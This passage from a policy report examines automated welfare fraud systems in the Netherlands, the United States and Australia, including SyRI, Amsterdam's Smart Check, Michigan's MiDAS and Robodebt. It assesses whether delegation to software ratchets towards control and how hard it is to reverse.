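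Section 64 of the same act, which requires agencies to exchange data when they work together against fraud, also remained in force. The court also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, though it found that the report significantly affected the person it concerned.

Parliament could therefore have passed a new law that allowed fewer categories of data and required outside approval for each project, audits of the indicators and letters to those affected. These safeguards would have reduced the savings, but they would not have required officials to do the sorting themselves again.

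### The childcare benefits scandal

A different system was involved in much greater harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine learning model to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. *The Algorithm Addiction*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, explains that the model illegally counted dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, and some fell into poverty. The accusations rested only partly on the model, so the number is weak evidence of its error rate, but the case shows what can follow when officials act on suspicion that software helped to create.

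The scandal became public in 2019, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Hague judgment had little to do with this. The childcare model did not depend on the SyRI law, so striking down that law did not affect the model.

The benefits authorities also used the childcare model beyond its original purpose. Lighthouse Reports obtained plans for LSI projects in which the authorities used a risk model to flag suspicious addresses, and later confirmed that it was the childcare model. This function creep is worrying because a tool for checking one benefit had helped to choose homes for general fraud investigations.

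### Neighbourhood projects after the ruling

Those projects continued after SyRI ended. The journalists asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud and learned that it did, with national agencies, in one low-income neighbourhood, Overvecht. They then found dozens of similar neighbourhoods. One indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The data included water consumption, as in the Waterproof project.

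Legal experts and members of the coalition that had sued told the journalists that this was a slightly adapted SyRI. That may be true of the method, but the agencies now relied on Section 64, without the SyRI law's specific rules on data categories and retention. Residents may therefore have had less protection on those points than before.

The minister responded in 2022 with an external review. In November 2023 two ministers wrote to parliament that the partners would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished a new privacy assessment, but could continue those already under way. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published the letter as *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2023). Lighthouse Reports, in *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024), described the decision more broadly, as a halt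 to all such projects.

The approach ended in May 2025. In a letter with the same title (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the minister explained that too few of the partners still supported it. The steering group also changed its name, because the old one had the wrong associations. It now runs themed projects, still under Section 64, and was exploring one on migrant workers when the minister wrote. He promised that no project involving data sharing would start until all safeguards were in place. He was also considering permanent regional teams, partly because they would reduce administrative work.

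### A new law on sharing data

On 24 April 2020, eleven weeks after the judgment, the government introduced a bill, known as the WGS, on data processing by partnerships of authorities (memorandum to a later amendment, Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2023). Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, discussed the bill as part of the government's response to the ruling and called it arguably more invasive than the SyRI law. Officials had presumably started writing it before the judges ruled, since such a bill is hard to draft in so little time.

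They criticised an early version of the bill, which the government then changed substantially. The Council of State concluded that the revisions largely met its requirements, according to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024. The act took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex care and safety problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The partnership that had used SyRI is not one of them, so the act did not bring SyRI back.

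The WGS repairs some of the faults the court found. It specifies which information the partners may share and why, and Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that people receive a notice when organisations exchange their data. The union federation that joined the SyRI case still feared new benefits scandals.

The act also allows expansion without a new statute each time. Rules adding participants to two of the partnerships took effect at the same time as the act, according to Staatsblad (2025), the official gazette. The government can also designate further partnerships, though parliament passed a separate act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), to secure a say in this.

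### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud detection system that would avoid these problems. Its welfare caseworkers screen applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

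The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out age, gender and nationality, chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and had the system assessed for its effects on privacy and human rights. On paper, the system addressed much of what the Hague court had found lacking in SyRI.

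A council that represented benefit recipients still objected, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This argument has some force, because when fraud is rare, a tool can flag more honest applicants than fraudulent ones. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, a tool that catches 24 of them but also flags a tenth of the honest applicants would flag 97 honest people. However, the city was also looking for incorrect applications, which were more common than fraud.

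The first test used real applications, but without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Result | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

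The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the second measure, because they were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the third, because flags on them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, reducing one disparity tends to increase another. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training cases by nationality, and the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

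In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than others.

A higher cut-off might have solved the problem of too many flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably greatly overestimated how many cases were problematic. The change in bias was harder to explain. The evidence is also limited. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced human screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly on the same files, although the Pulitzer Center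 reports that caseworkers reviewed them in parallel.

The project manager wanted about twelve more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very hard to justify. The city had spent an estimated €535,000, which the projected savings would have covered in less than three months if they had been real.

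Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists Smart Check as out of use. It still contains the city's original argument that the model was proportionate because it could judge applications better than staff and so would lead to fewer needless investigations. The pilot gave no reason to believe that the model was accurate enough to support this argument. The city had tested whether its tool worked before adopting it, which the Hague court had not required of the state.

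Caseworkers took back the screening, which reversed the delegation. This was easy because they were still employed and the pilot had lasted only a few months. But claimants returned to an unfair process, since the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reversed, redirected or made lawful

The Hague judgment removed SyRI's legal basis, but agencies continued to link files to find suspects. In welfare, they moved the practice to neighbourhood projects under Section 64 and later to projects on particular themes. For organised crime, the WGS gave data sharing a firmer legal basis with more safeguards, though that bill might well have passed without the ruling.

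The end of the neighbourhood projects was a further retreat, but the SyRI ruling was only partly responsible. The agencies continued the projects for years after the ruling and reconsidered only after journalists had exposed them and outside reviewers had examined their work. The ruling also had little immediate effect on other agencies. Amnesty International's *Netherlands: Profiled without protection* shows that DUO, which pays student grants, used a discriminatory risk profile to select students for checks from 2012 until 2023.

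These events support the first half of the ratchet hypothesis better than the second. Earlier data linking clearly helped to produce SyRI. But the advance from Waterproof to the SyRI statute took about nine years, and the retreat from the lawsuit to the end of the neighbourhood projects took about seven, so the retreat was not obviously slower. It did require a lawsuit, investigative reporting and several reviews. Rotterdam also suspended a biased fraud model, and Amsterdam and Leiden abandoned a scorecard that was more than twenty years old.

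Agencies may soon search their files to find people who miss out on support, not only to detect fraud. A bill described in Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, would let benefit agencies and municipalities approach people who are not receiving support to which they are entitled. A parliamentary committee debated it on 7 September 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and critic of Smart Check, had asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find such people. Mistakes in this kind of search would do less harm than a false accusation of fraud, but agencies may still need to combine a lot of personal data.

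## The United States: six welfare systems examined for a ratchet

Los Angeles County already does something like what the Dutch government has proposed. Its software combines records from several agencies to predict which residents are likely to lose their homes, so the county can offer them help. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, asks why some American welfare systems support people while others police them, and whether systems slide towards policing more easily than they come back. He calls this an institutional ratchet. However, he measures who bears the burden when a system makes a mistake, not how much officials have delegated to it.

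### What the study measures

In Dedyaev's terms, a system leans towards support if the state bears the cost of errors, for instance by helping someone who did not need help, and towards control if the recipient does, for instance by losing a benefit or paying a penalty. He assumes that every system contains some of both and that the balance can shift.

He looked at six state and county systems, first at launch and again after a period of political or budgetary pressure. If an outside body had intervened, he added a third time point. At each point he scored six features:

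- whether the system does what its official purpose says
- how well appeals work
- how firmly the law ties people's entitlements to the system
- where humans oversee it, and how much
- which results the agency advertises
- who pays for false positives, such as wrongful accusations

The score for appeals, for example, runs from 0, where appeals are absent or a formality, to 3, where appeals work and the state bears the cost of errors. Dedyaev used 52 documents to code six features at fourteen time points, which makes 84 cells. His list of cases has only thirteen time points, which would make 78.

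He tested four propositions and stated in advance what would refute each of them.

| Proposition | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Each system combines support and control, and institutional design sets the balance. | A system that stably does only one of the two, whatever its design |
| Systems drift towards control more often than towards support. | An agency that moves a system back through routine management, with no outside compulsion |
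| Drift happens because the results of control are easier to measure and to use politically. | Agencies that regularly publicise prevented harm with as much political effect as savings |
| Going back takes outside force and costs about ten times as much as the original shift. | A reversal through ordinary management at a cost similar to that of the original shift |

Dedyaev concludes that all four propositions passed. He devised the theory and did all the coding himself. He offers the full codebook as a safeguard, but a second coder might still have read some documents differently. He also picked each case because it makes some part of the ratchet visible, so the study cannot show how common drift is.

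### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan Public (2011) reported that Michigan's unemployment agency had missed overpayments and fraud while claims surged during the Great Recession, at an estimated cost of $260 million. In 2011, the agency began developing new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A federal appeals court wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

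The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described how MiDAS worked. The system looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had stated, and sent those claimants a questionnaire. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, or fourteen on paper, the system recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if she ticked certain answers, even if she indicated she had not meant to give false information. The rules could not tell a lie from a mistake. She then had thirty days to appeal. After that, the state demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and it could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

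Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the next year, and she did not respond. A year later it demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

MiDAS was on rung 5 because it decided adverse cases alone, but it used fixed rules that the agency had written. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Consultants had advised the agency to stop at rung 3, where the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. Even then, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The consultants also wanted to end a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh. That hesitation was one of the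 ways officials had used their discretion.

The agency also replaced its questionnaire with one whose answers the software could process easily. The new form no longer warned claimants that the agency would treat a failure to reply as fraud. The Dutch student grants office had also redesigned its forms to suit its computers, but over decades. Michigan seems to have moved from decisions by staff to decisions by software in one project, which counts against the idea that agencies reach the top rungs by small steps.

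Staff could still decide some fraud cases, but they applied the same rules as the software. It was not always clear whether a person or the software had decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the record attributed them to "batch", the label for automatic processing, and the case had passed through its final stages within seconds.

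### How many accusations were false

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed the cases that MiDAS had decided without human backup and found that 93% were wrong. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) puts the number of wrongful cases at 20,000 or more, which implies that the review covered about 21,500. Government Technology reports that people had some involvement in about 28,000 further findings, with a lower but still significant error rate, so the 93% does not apply to everyone the agency accused.

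Another common figure is 92%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes it to the state auditor, while Metro Times traces a matching number to the agency's own review of cases from the administrative court. Either way, it describes people who appealed, who probably had better cases than average, so it is a poor estimate for the whole system.

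Dedyaev writes that MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) gives the same number, but for workers who can sue. If the agency had falsely accused all of them, about 70% of the findings with human involvement would also have to be wrong. This is possible because staff used the same rules, but the firmer figure is at least 20,000.

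### Twenty-two months or nine years

Dedyaev's main evidence that reversal is slow and expensive comes from Michigan. He writes that the state started the automatic accusations with a single administrative decision in 2013 but needed nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement to turn them off.

Court records do not support this account of either the start or the end. The state hired the software company in August 2011, two years before the launch. A federal judge, in an opinion published by FindLaw, described MiDAS as a "large, comprehensive modernization project". The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. Claimants had filed a federal lawsuit that April, but no court had yet ordered the change. That autumn, the agency said employees would double-check the system's findings (FOX 17, 2016). By the following year, according to Metro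 Times, employees were reviewing and issuing all fraud decisions.

In the federal case, *Zynda*, the state agreed to suspend collections and review its automated findings, and Michigan later passed a law against fraud decisions based solely on computer-detected discrepancies. Compensation took nine years. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages for a violation of their due process rights if state law offered no other remedy. The $20 million settlement followed in 2024. Divided equally among 40,000 people, it would come to $500 each before legal costs.

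Cahoo's own lawsuit was less successful, and in 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case. The judges found that the supervisors had not violated any clearly established right, because the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost any current benefits and could have appealed before the state took their money.

The switch-off comes close to the kind of routine reversal that would refute Dedyaev's second and fourth propositions. His timeline omits it, because one time point covers the automatic decisions up to 2015 and the next starts with the settlement in 2017. He could reply that the lawsuit forced the agency to act. He could also point out that the state kept taking money from Mendyk until July 2016, almost a year after the software had stopped deciding cases. Although little had changed for her by his measure, the cost of errors, the delegation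 had ended quickly.

Michigan did not return to where it had started either. From 2020 to 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Political pressure had also turned back towards control. An audit reported by Bridge Michigan estimated that $10.2 billion in pandemic payments went to people who were, or might have been, ineligible. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency replied that it had cracked down on fraud, and that lawmakers of both parties had earlier urged it to get money out fast.

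### New York's $36 billion

New York's Department of Labor was using artificial intelligence to find false unemployment claims by August 2020, BTPM (2020) reported. That month the department announced that it had stopped 42,000 claims worth $1 billion, according to Olean Times Herald's *NY Labor Dept. says it thwarted $1B in fraudulent jobless claims* (2020). Newsday later reported totals of 1.1 million claims and $12.3 billion. Government Technology's *Preventing Benefits Fraud with AI and Analytics*, a marketing paper for AI tools, gives 1.5 million claims and $33 billion. The commissioner's figure eventually passed $36 billion.

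By these totals, the first 1.1 million claims were worth about $11,000 each, but the next 400,000 would have to be worth about $52,000 each. Unless the later claims were far larger, the department seems to have changed how it valued the claims it stopped.

The New York State Comptroller could not confirm the $36 billion total because the department had no documents to support it and refused to hand over data for an independent estimate (*DiNapoli*, 2022). The department also could not say whether its own procedures had uncovered the fraud or whether victims of identity theft had reported it, so nobody can tell how much of the saving, if any, the software produced. The Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, adds that the commissioner had refused to estimate how much the department had paid to fraudsters.

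New York did lose money to fraud, about $11 billion in the year to March 2021 by the comptroller's estimate. The comptroller criticised the department for introducing an online identity check, ID.me, only after people had filed about 80% of the claims. Dedyaev treats the audit as outside pressure that failed because the comptroller could not enforce it, but much of that pressure was for more control. The comptroller also objected that the department had not recorded which applicants struggled with the identity check. ID.me had warned in 2018 that older people, people on low incomes and recent migrants were at a disadvantage.

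New York's emergency measure became permanent. The New York Governor's Office's *Governor Hochul Announces Crackdown On Unemployment Insurance Fraud* presents a new system as part of a four-year modernisation plan, and Dedyaev reports that the department extended its fraud tool to a separate fund for excluded workers. He also finds that appeals got worse, since the department could find fraud without proving intent and claimants had trouble reaching a live agent. The clearest sign in the six cases of one step preparing the next is a department spokesperson's statement, quoted in Route Fifty's *UI modernization, identity verification limit state fraud loss* (2023), that the identity checks "created a framework to lay out further protections in the future".

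New York has since replaced the old underlying computer system for $188 million, and the changeover delayed payments (Wooten, 2026, *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments*). Claimants can now file claims and resolve delays online, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system* (2026). That may take work away from staff without giving the software any more power to decide who has committed fraud.

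### Systems that did not slide

Los Angeles launched its Homelessness Prevention Unit in 2021. The conditions for a slide towards control were present, since California had spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising. Yet Dedyaev found no change in any of his six features over four years. He gives four reasons. The unit's software cannot penalise anyone, so the county bears the consequences of its mistakes. People exercise judgement before the county acts on the software's output, so the output is not itself a decision. No law ties anyone's entitlements to the software. And the county lets researchers test the programme experimentally. Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme substantially reduced homelessness, but the main experimental results are not yet public.

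Counting only false positives may understate the harm this system does. Suppose the county has 100 places and gives 30 to people who would have kept their homes anyway. This wastes some money, but it also leaves 30 other people who needed a place without one. They have nothing to appeal, and probably never learn that the software did not select them.

Washington State uses a similar model to direct support to young people leaving foster care. Its designers wrote down which kind of error they were willing to tolerate. The legislature intervened in 2018 and 2022 to keep the programme focused on support, adding money the second time. Dedyaev calls these interventions relatively cheap and easy to repeat. But they reinforced a system that already leaned towards support, so they do not show that a state can cheaply reverse one that punishes people.

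In Illinois, the software assigns people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to a private health plan if they do not choose one. After ninety days the choice becomes fixed. The state expanded this from a pilot to about 80% of its Medicaid recipients and gave it a firmer basis in law. Dedyaev counts this as routine drift towards control, but counts Washington's two acts as outside interventions. If new legislation counts as routine when it moves towards control and as outside intervention when it moves away, the definitions themselves produce some of the asymmetry.

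Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to help screen child welfare cases since 2016. Researchers have evaluated the score, journalists have investigated it and federal officials have examined its effect on civil rights. Dedyaev writes that none of his six features shifted in nine years of this scrutiny. Published data show that staff still override the score, but families still cannot appeal and still bear the consequences of errors. However, he reports that one of the six features, the results the county publicised, shifted towards support in the tool's second phase, so he may have overlooked a small move in that direction.

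### Counting savings and counting harm

Dedyaev argues that the drift occurs because an agency can cite money saved and fraud detected in this year's budget request, but has no record of the families who avoided homelessness. Politicians therefore reward control, and agencies provide more of it. He reports that in Michigan the growth of the penalty fund was treated as a public achievement. The *Mathews v. Eldridge* test also works badly if an agency has recorded a safeguard's costs but not its benefits.

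New York supports this explanation only in part. Prevented fraud is as hypothetical as prevented homelessness, because someone has to guess how long an impostor would have kept collecting payments. The department could not document its $36 billion figure, so the amount was not easy to measure, but the department could announce it with little penalty. Prevented harm can also be measured if someone pays for the work, as Los Angeles does with its experiment. Dedyaev accepts this and concludes that the imbalance comes from budget politics rather than from the nature of the two quantities.

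Auditors can push an agency to catch more fraud or to treat the people it accuses more fairly. In 2011 Michigan's auditor counted missed fraud, but FOX 17 reports that in 2016 the office criticised the agency for not clearly telling people why it had accused them.

Crises may explain more of the drift than Dedyaev allows. He plays down their role partly by comparing New York with Michigan, and he mistakenly writes that both systems arose from the pandemic. Michigan's system, MiDAS, was already six years old by then. But it followed the surge in claims during the Great Recession, so both states' unemployment agencies automated fraud detection after receiving more claims than they could handle, though Illinois drifted without a comparable surge.

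### The cost of errors and the extent of delegation

Who bears the cost of errors can change separately from how much an agency delegates to software. Making appeals harder shifts the cost onto claimants without delegating anything more. Letting software approve claims alone delegates more, but the state still bears the cost if it absorbs any overpayments. The six cases therefore look different when compared by how much the software does.

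| System | Drift that Dedyaev found | Change in delegation after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment fraud | Towards control, then partly back | Reduced: automatic fraud decisions ended in 2015 |
| New York, unemployment fraud | Towards control | Wider: extended to another fund |
| Illinois, health plan assignment | Towards control | Wider: from a pilot to the whole state |
| Allegheny County, child welfare | None overall | None reported |
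| Los Angeles County, homelessness | None | None reported |
| Washington State, foster care | Ambivalent, with support reinforced by law | None reported |

Only one of the six systems clearly changed rungs after launch, and it moved down. Two spread to more people. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, but they give little support to a ratchet in delegation. The study was also not designed to find one, because Dedyaev starts coding when a system is introduced. He therefore does not examine the step from official to software, or whether an earlier step had made it easier. Only his score for human oversight directly concerns who does the work, and he found that it stayed stable in established systems.

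The study suggests why an agency might leave a bad system running. If claimants bear the cost of errors, the agency's accounts show mainly the savings on staff, so managers have no financial reason to bring the examiners back. In Michigan, the agency could even collect penalties from people it had falsely accused. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the county loses a place in the programme when it offers help by mistake.

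## Australia: removing the human check from debt recovery

Australia's welfare agency also made benefit recipients pay for its software's mistakes, on a larger scale than Michigan did with MiDAS. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages about A$4,000 per person. The scheme calculated these debts largely by dividing a person's yearly income by 26.

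### What officials used to check

Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, had long used computers to help its staff. Two of its programs, ADEX and MultiCal, calculated debts and printed the results in a form that few recipients could follow. According to a chapter in *Automated States*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), the early systems brought large efficiency gains and guarded against the worst errors while the agency cut its staff drastically and lost many of its more skilled people. Those cuts may also have made removing the human check more attractive, since the agency had fewer experienced officials to review cases by hand.

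Centrelink also compared its records with those of the tax office. The tax data gave a person's income for a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A mismatch was therefore a reason to ask questions. To prove a debt, an official had to find out when the person had earned the money. Robodebt removed most of this checking.

### How averaging creates a debt

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system worked. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the recipient to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they did not.

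Take a man who earns $26,000 in the first half of the financial year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no earnings. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules, so suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
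| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on his actual income | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not relevant, as he made no claim | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200, although he owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim unemployment benefits for only part of a year usually do so because their income has changed, so they are less likely than most people to have the steady income the scheme assumed.

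### Moving the work to the recipient

Debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a letter sent in 2016 might concern a job that had ended more than five years earlier. The man in the example would have to find payslips or bank statements from that time. If he did not, the inference became a debt even though no official had established when he worked. This corresponds to rung 5 of the five-rung scale.

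Part of the efficiency gain was therefore a transfer of work, since somebody still had to find out when he had earned the money.

The agency sometimes added a penalty to the debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme objected, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, that a penalty required compelling evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. Officials had apparently assumed that any debt produced by averaging meant the recipient had failed to report something.

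### How the legal warnings disappeared

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that a Human Services minute set out the scheme's main features in June 2014 and did not identify legislation as an obstacle. Social Services asked for its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time.

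A Cabinet committee nevertheless approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. It was part of a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The Royal Commission found that the document before the ministers did not mention the averaging, which made the scheme cheap, or say that the scheme might be illegal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

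The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was also examining it. This was a good opportunity to stop, but another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the anti-corruption commission. The Royal Commission had found that she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting that January. The Ombudsman later received the advice with an explanation that falsely suggested the scheme had changed since the lawyers considered it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed.

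The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

### Appeals that changed single cases

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. An agency that loses such an appeal can cancel that one debt and keep using the method on everyone else. According to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book, tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors.

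The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected, which erased the apparent savings from those debts. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms".

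The Australian case is better evidence for a ratchet than the Dutch or American cases. The scheme went from a first memo at Human Services to Cabinet approval in nine months, but it ended nearly three years after the public criticism of late 2016, and the government then had to repay the money. But much of that delay came from officials concealing the problem. The software itself was easy to switch off, and if officials had answered honestly in early 2017, the scheme might have ended within two years of its launch.

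The method was unlawful regardless of how much it saved, so no court needed to apply a proportionality test, which would have weighed the savings against the harm to recipients.

### What simple arithmetic implies about AI

Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic that neither learned from data nor exercised judgement. Although critics of AI in government often cite the case, it is therefore little evidence of how often a statistical model or a language model would make mistakes. It is evidence of what happens when an authority acts on a weak inference and leaves the affected person to disprove it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme blamed automation in this sense, and the Ombudsman later quoted its finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

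More advanced software would not have fixed the central problem, because the annual tax figure did not show when the man in the example had worked, and no model could have reliably inferred that from the total. A language model might have helped by reading payslips and letters cheaply enough for the agency to resume checking each case. Whether an agency would use it for that or to send more letters depends on what its managers want to save.

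Lawyers saw the flaw in the method before the scheme began, and it was simple enough for tribunals and journalists to explain in a sentence, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. Making a system explainable helps only if somebody with the power to stop it listens to the explanation. The case is also a reason for concern about more complex systems, because people who received a debt from a model with hundreds of variables would find it harder to show what had gone wrong.

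### Tools that stayed and tools that stopped

Evidence from other Australian social services is mixed. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a statistical tool, sorts unemployed people by their risk of remaining out of work, which affects how much help they get. Its basic design survived for nearly two decades after critics first warned of its risks. The chapter in *Automated States* cites Davidson, who attributes this largely to low cost and path dependence, meaning that earlier choices made later changes harder.

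The agency that funds disability support, by contrast, gave up two plans. It piloted a chatbot called Nadia to take over some of the contact with clients, but abandoned it after judging that a single wrong decision could disrupt someone's life too badly. In 2021 it also shelved a proposal to replace caseworkers' evaluations with standard scores and then assign each person one of 400 template budgets. The proposal was partly meant to save staff and processing time. According to the chapter, the agency dropped it "at least in that form", so it may return.

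### Automatic cancellations for job seekers

In July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, the government introduced another largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Private employment companies set most of these tasks. People who repeatedly fail to complete them enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure can end their payment. If it does, they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

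An official at Services Australia (formerly Human Services) first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. This matched the law until April 2022, when parliament changed the rule that the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled to say that it "may" be. An official then also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

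Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the resulting cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Indigenous Australians made up 46% of the people affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

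The employment department, which had instructed the drafters, thought the amendment reflected existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important", but it raised no further concerns after the department assured it that processes would stay the same.

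In the Dutch student grants system, legislators removed discretion from the law, and computers then made the decisions. In Australia, parliament restored discretion to the law, but the software kept applying the old rules. Changing the law is evidently not enough to restore human judgement if the software has no step at which an official can exercise it. However, the department never intended to reduce automation, so the case does not clearly show a failed attempt to do so.

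The department was also slow to stop the cancellations. Outside lawyers pointed out the problem in September 2023, and the department received draft advice in March 2024, but the cancellations continued until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. In 2025, an independent review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable, partly through repeated changes, and Deloitte could not vouch for the system's decisions.

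By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,964, or about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to resolve the agencies' error. Robodebt had placed the same burden on its recipients.

### The penalties that came back

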